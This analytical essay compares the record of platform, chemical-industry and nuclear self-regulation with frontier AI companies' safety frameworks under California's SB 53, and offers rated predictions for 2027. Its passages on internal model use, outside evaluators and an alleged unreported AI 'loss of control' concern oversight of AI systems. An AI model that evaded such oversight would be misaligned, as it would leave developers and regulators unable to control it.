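The first premise is well supported, since the large platforms announced many changes and some of the defaults worked when outsiders tested them. It is less certain that the law caused these changes, which limits how well they predict what AI companies will do. Platforms made them when a legal duty coincided with public pressure, and we know much less about what platforms do when a duty applies but few people are paying attention.

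The evidence for the second premise is weaker. The ICO's review found changes in every area except recommender systems, but the numbers are small, there was no control group, and the ICO had not yet asked for specific changes to recommender systems. Some of the changes it counted were modest. For example, two platforms made changes on age assurance, but one blocked accounts with no birth date until the user supplied one and the other applied the Code's protections to everyone, so neither had to build an age check.

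The premise also treats cost and ease of checking as one factor. Making profiles private is cheap and easy to check, and changing a recommender system is neither, so measures that are cheap but hard to check, or expensive but easy to check, are more informative.

| | Easy for outsiders to check | Hard for outsiders to check |
|---|---|---|
| Fairly cheap | Private profiles and warnings: many platforms acted | Written risk assessments: Reddit had not assessed the risks to children by the end of 2024 |
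| Costly | Age checks: 46 of 70 platforms use at least one method | Recommender systems: no known changes from the ICO's strategy |

The figure for age checks comes from Wood's second report, as Posos Devrani presents it. Most of the platforms had introduced age checks despite the cost, while Reddit went without a much cheaper risk assessment for more than three years. If these cases are typical, compliance depends more on how easily a measure can be checked than on how much it costs.

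These examples may not be typical, since each cell contains only one or two that are well documented. Ofcom also backed age checks with the power to fine a company 10% of its revenue, and some of the 46 platforms use methods that children easily get past. A regulator can make a hidden duty checkable by asking to see the work, as the ICO did with the risk assessment for Snap's chatbot. The second premise is plausible, but its claim about checkability is better supported than its claim about cost.

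### Do AI companies face similar incentives?

In both industries, a safeguard costs the company money and mostly benefits other people, competitors may do without it, and the company holds most of the evidence about whether it works. But several differences make the platforms' record an uncertain guide to how AI companies will behave.

There are far fewer frontier AI developers than companies subject to COPPA. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) found twelve developers that had published a safety framework since the Seoul summit, whereas COPPA applies to thousands of companies. A small watchdog can check every major AI release against the developer's own promises, as the Midas Project did with OpenAI's coding model, but no charity could do that for every children's app.

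Google and Meta have long records as platforms, while Anthropic and OpenAI have little or none. This difference matters because a company's own history seems to predict its behaviour. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, found that organisations with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to keep their promises to regulate themselves.

Grades in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) loosely fit this idea. On a scale where an A is worth 4.0, Anthropic scored 2.66 and OpenAI 2.28, ahead of Google DeepMind at 2.01 and Meta at 1.32. But Mistral and DeepSeek, which have no history as social media platforms, both scored under 0.5, so such a history can't be the main explanation for a low grade.

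Many people at AI companies also say they fear the harm their products could do. At Anthropic they include the chief executive, Dario Amodei, whereas worried employees at Meta, such as Frances Haugen, ended up as whistleblowers. But someone who fears the technology can still decide that stopping is more dangerous, as Amodei has.

Outside evaluators now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, whereas two platforms refused a voluntary audit by the ICO. If companies neglect a duty mainly because nobody can see what they are doing, METR's access to Anthropic should reduce neglect there for as long as the access lasts.

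Other differences make the outlook worse. A tester can check in about a minute whether a teenager's account is private. Measuring how much a model would help someone make a biological weapon takes an experiment with human participants, known as an uplift trial. The Future of Life Institute found that no company had run one on the flagship models in the institute's assessment.

Companies can also make their own thresholds harder to measure. Google DeepMind's framework once gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of dangerously fast AI research. According to Zhu, a later version removed the number and the dates and referred only to "historical rates", though the company's announcement said it had "sharpened" its definitions.

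AI companies' policies change faster than children's online privacy rules do. Zhu counts nine versions of Anthropic's policy since 2023, while the FTC made no major update to the COPPA rule between 2013 and 2025. By the time a regulator finishes investigating a model, the company may have replaced both the model and the framework it was supposed to follow.

Harm to children also tends to show up early. Parents noticed it, journalists reported it and families sued while regulators could still act. The catastrophes that SB 53 covers might come without such warning, so a company could neglect a safeguard for years without visible consequences. Near misses such as the Hugging Face intrusion provide some feedback, but only if someone notices and discloses them.

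AI companies also have more reason to race than platforms do. Platforms compete for teenagers' attention, but delaying one feature by a few weeks rarely affects who wins. Frontier developers are often only months apart and think the lead matters a great deal. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind's chief executive all endorsed the option of a pause in 2026, but only if several companies in several countries stopped together on the same verifiable terms. None promised to pause first. Anthropic has since delayed a training run on its own initiative, so racing doesn't rule out every step that could set a company back.

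The third premise is only partly right. AI companies have the same reasons as platforms to neglect an expensive duty when outsiders can't easily see whether they meet it, and the race between them adds another. But some AI companies have leaders with a personal reason to take the duty seriously, and evaluators who might notice if the company neglected it.

### Self-regulation in chemicals and nuclear power

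Older industries provide some evidence about which of these differences matter. In the 1980s the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The industry's American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that all its members had to adopt.

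The programme had a lot in common with today's AI safety frameworks. Its codes contained more than 100 management practices but no emissions limits. Each company set its own targets, chose how to meet them and graded its own progress once a year. The programme did not require anyone outside the company to check the results, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members' toxic emissions with those of other chemical companies, allowing for the size of each plant and what it made. Companies that polluted more than similar firms were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members reduced their pollution no faster than non-members. Some tests suggested they were slower, but that result disappeared after controlling for fixed differences between companies, so "no faster" is the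 safer conclusion. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, used data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and corrected for the fact that companies chose whether to join. They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants, at a time when the average plant was cutting its pollution by about 4% a year.

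Still, the industry as a whole cut its toxic emissions by nearly half over the period King and Lenox studied, and it improved faster after 1990 than before. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped by drawing attention to companies that had not joined. If so, AI companies' voluntary promises could do some good by making companies that haven't made them look bad, even if the signatories themselves change very little.

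Researchers could detect Responsible Care's failure only because American law made plants report their emissions to a public database. Frontier AI has no such database, so an AI version of the programme could fail in the same way with no public data to show it.

The nuclear industry did much better. American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Its inspectors visit each site about every two years and grade it from one to five. INPO's president reads out the grades at a private meeting of the utilities' chief executives, and a good grade lowers a plant's insurance premiums. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes the chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, describing INPO's process as "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

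INPO can also call on the regulator. According to King and Lenox, it has twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case. Operators also have some financial reason to run plants safely. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million, so a well-run plant is usually more profitable.

The public never sees INPO's grades, so a company can take a safeguard seriously even when the public can't check it. It may be enough that a competent inspector can check the safeguard and report a bad result to someone who can act on it. METR's access to Anthropic meets the first condition better than the second. METR can publish its disagreement with the company, subject to redactions, but no regulator is prepared to shut down a model because of a bad report.

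The two programmes differ in too many ways to show which condition mattered. Andrew King, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, concludes that successful programmes have outside pressure or a threat of regulation behind them, impartial evaluation of compliance, and a forum for revising the rules. Inspection alone may not be enough. Responsible Care introduced third-party certification in 2005, but this did not clearly make members' emissions fall faster than other plants'.

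Short and Toffel's research suggests that surveillance strongly affects whether companies keep their promises to police themselves. Ruvinsky's *Virtue or Else* reports that regulators' surveillance matters more than their threats, and that activists can provide some of it. If that holds for AI, SB 53's low cap on penalties is a smaller weakness than the lack of routine official checks on whether companies follow their frameworks.

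The chemical and nuclear cases also bear on whether sincere fear would lead AI companies to restrain themselves. King and Lenox note that pollution hurt chemical companies mainly through their shared reputation, so the trade association could protect its members by improving the public's opinion of them. Fishermen, by contrast, lose their living if the fish disappear. An AI catastrophe could kill the developers' own families, so for the worst risks the companies are more like the fishermen. But fishermen who know the danger can still overfish if they expect everyone else to, and the conditions that AI companies attach to a pause follow the same logic.

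Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, take a more hopeful view of nuclear power and aviation. They argue that groups such as the Frontier Model Forum can use the companies' expertise to reduce risk, and make recommendations for both these groups and national regulators. Their hope is reasonable if AI companies copy INPO's inspections and its link to the regulator. An industry forum without those features would look more like Responsible Care.

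Even INPO is struggling to attract new firms. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors belonged to INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. Some of the others said it was too early to commit, and INPO was in talks with several more developers. But fast-moving startups that have never experienced an accident seem harder to recruit than utilities that had just lived through Three Mile Island, and frontier AI companies have more in common with the startups.

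### Four AI duties

We can test the conclusion by rating four duties on cost, outside checks and penalties, then deriving a prediction for each. Three come from SB 53. The fourth is limiting how a company uses its own models, which the law mostly leaves to the company's framework.

| Duty | Cost | Outside checks | Maximum penalty under SB 53 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Low | Easy | $1m per violation | Nearly all publish, then loosen the text |
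| Secure model weights | High | Very hard | $1m per violation, for breaking its own framework | Less security than the promises imply |
| Report incidents | Low to file, possibly high afterwards | Hard | $1m per violation | Report what would come out anyway, and define the rest narrowly |
| Limit internal use | Very high | Almost impossible without inside access | None, unless the framework promises limits | Plenty of description, few limits |

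The penalty hardly varies, so this example can't show how much penalties matter. The ratings are also judgements made after most of the events, so a correct prediction is weaker evidence than a real forecast would be.

The prediction about publishing was correct. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all have frameworks, and that the four companies in its index without one are Mistral and three Chinese developers.

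Later revisions to the frameworks also fit the platform record. Zhu compared successive versions, commitment by commitment, and checked whether someone who read only the company's own account of a revision would learn about each material change. The reader would not learn about 64% of the changes. The accounts mentioned about half of these only in general terms and omitted the rest, which made up 30% of all material changes.

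Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. Companies were less open about weakenings than about improvements. Readers couldn't identify 60% of changes before SB 53 took effect and 67% afterwards. The justification SB 53 requires doesn't have to list every commitment a change affects.

The comparison over time rests on eight revisions, too few to show that the law had no effect. If we include the 173 new commitments that companies added, just under half of all the changes weakened a commitment. Claude models did the first round of coding and the reliability checks, and no human apart from Zhu coded the changes independently. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies in the study. When other Claude models re-coded a sample, the main results changed by only a few points, but those models may miss the same things.

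Nobody outside the companies can tell whether the prediction about model weights is right. Wang and colleagues' low scores for weight security could reflect poor security or sensible secrecy. The Future of Life Institute did not try to grade companies' investment in weight security because companies rarely disclose it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, but a competent thief would try to keep the theft secret.

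AI companies' safety promises are often too vague to test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's plan to make its model weights "extremely difficult" to steal, first for criminals and other non-state groups and eventually for governments. The assessment gave the developer no credit for measurable security thresholds because the plan contained no numbers.

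There is also good reason to doubt this prediction. A private account protects a teenager and may cost Meta money, whereas secure weights protect the AI company's own investment of hundreds of millions of dollars. The company therefore has a reason to pay for security, at least up to the value of what it could lose, though it may still spend too little because a theft could harm the public far more than the company. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) also calls protecting weights from the most capable attackers one of the hardest problems in AI security, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* expects some measures, such as securing hardware supply chains, to take years. Weak security in 2026 could therefore be a sign of either neglect or unfinished work.

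The record on incidents is mixed. OpenAI publicly disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, although California did not require a report. This appears to count against the prediction, but Hugging Face knew it had been attacked and could have told the public itself. If true, California's allegation that OpenAI told the public about only a minority of its losses of control would fit the prediction much better.

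The platform record mostly predicts how AI companies handle internal use of their models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes companies increasingly using powerful models to automate their own research, with limited outside oversight. SB 53 and New York's similar law require developers to write about the risks of internal use, but *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) says the laws leave companies significant discretion over what to include. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing of a model had finished only after its staff had been using it widely for some time. OpenAI was also the only company to explain how outside testing and internal use were related, so it would be unfair to conclude that the others are more careful.

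The theory's prediction was most clearly wrong about Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model in capabilities research. The duty is burdensome, hidden and not required by law, so the theory predicted that companies would do almost nothing. Anthropic's leaders may mean what they say about the danger. Or the wait may be a fairly small burden, since Lifland estimates its effect in weeks, and may earn goodwill from regulators who are considering much stricter limits. By early December Anthropic had only announced the wait.

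The companies' training pauses in the summer of 2026 and OpenAI's request to strengthen SB 53 also went further than the theory suggests. All of these followed embarrassing incidents, so public pressure may explain them, as it probably explains some of the platforms' changes in 2021. Public pressure is a weaker explanation for Anthropic's November delay, which no incident prompted.

Lack of time could also explain the predictions that came true. A company can publish a framework in a few months, but better security and a sensible policy on internal use take much longer. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, so even a company that intended to meet every duty would meet the easy ones first. The gap between easy and difficult duties should start to close in 2027 if time is the explanation, but stay about as wide if incentives are, unless someone starts checking compliance.

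### Predictions for 2027

The predictions below cover 2027, and the odds are rough judgements. The "five developers" are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

| Prediction | Odds | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' own accounts of their framework revisions will fail to identify at least half of the material changes, by Zhu's stricter measure | 80% | A repeat of the study that covers at least five revisions and finds a share below half |
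| California's first yearly summary will count fewer than ten critical safety incidents | 85% | A count of ten or more |
| At most one of the five developers will publish an outside audit confirming that its weights are secure against a stated level of government attacker | 90% | Two or more such audits |
| None of the other four developers will match Anthropic's 14-day wait and let an outside evaluator confirm that it kept to it | 85% | One company that does both |
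| If Britain's compulsory chatbot breaks take effect by November 2027, ChatGPT and Gemini will both have them on by default for under-18s within a month | 85% | A test with a British teenager's account that finds no break on either product |

The prediction about breaks also tests the theory's account of when companies will comply. The rule is specific, it applies to a large market, and anyone with a test account and some time can check whether companies follow it. If OpenAI or Google ignored the rule, ease of checking would matter much less than the platform record suggests. The prediction lapses if the government delays the rule.

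California's summary will contain only aggregated information (McGuireWoods, 2025), so it will be the hardest result to interpret. A low count could mean that the models caused few incidents, that companies did not report what they should have, or that the definition excluded most of what went wrong. A high count would be more informative, because it would show that companies were reporting events the public might never have discovered.

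A published outside audit of weight security would be stronger evidence against the theory than a new framework or a longer list of promises. Such an audit costs money and could go badly, and a company could easily cite security as a reason to keep the result private. If two developers published one without being legally required to, that would suggest that the platform record is too pessimistic a guide to AI companies, or that customers have begun to demand proof.

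Anthropic has about an even chance of keeping its own 14-day wait throughout 2027. The pressure to shorten it will grow if a competitor gets ahead. If METR confirms at the end of the year that Anthropic waited every time, that will support the view that the company's motives are sincere, but Anthropic may have kept its word because METR could check. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to find out whether Anthropic also kept a promise that put it at a disadvantage and that no evaluator could check, perhaps from documents that surface in a lawsuit years later.
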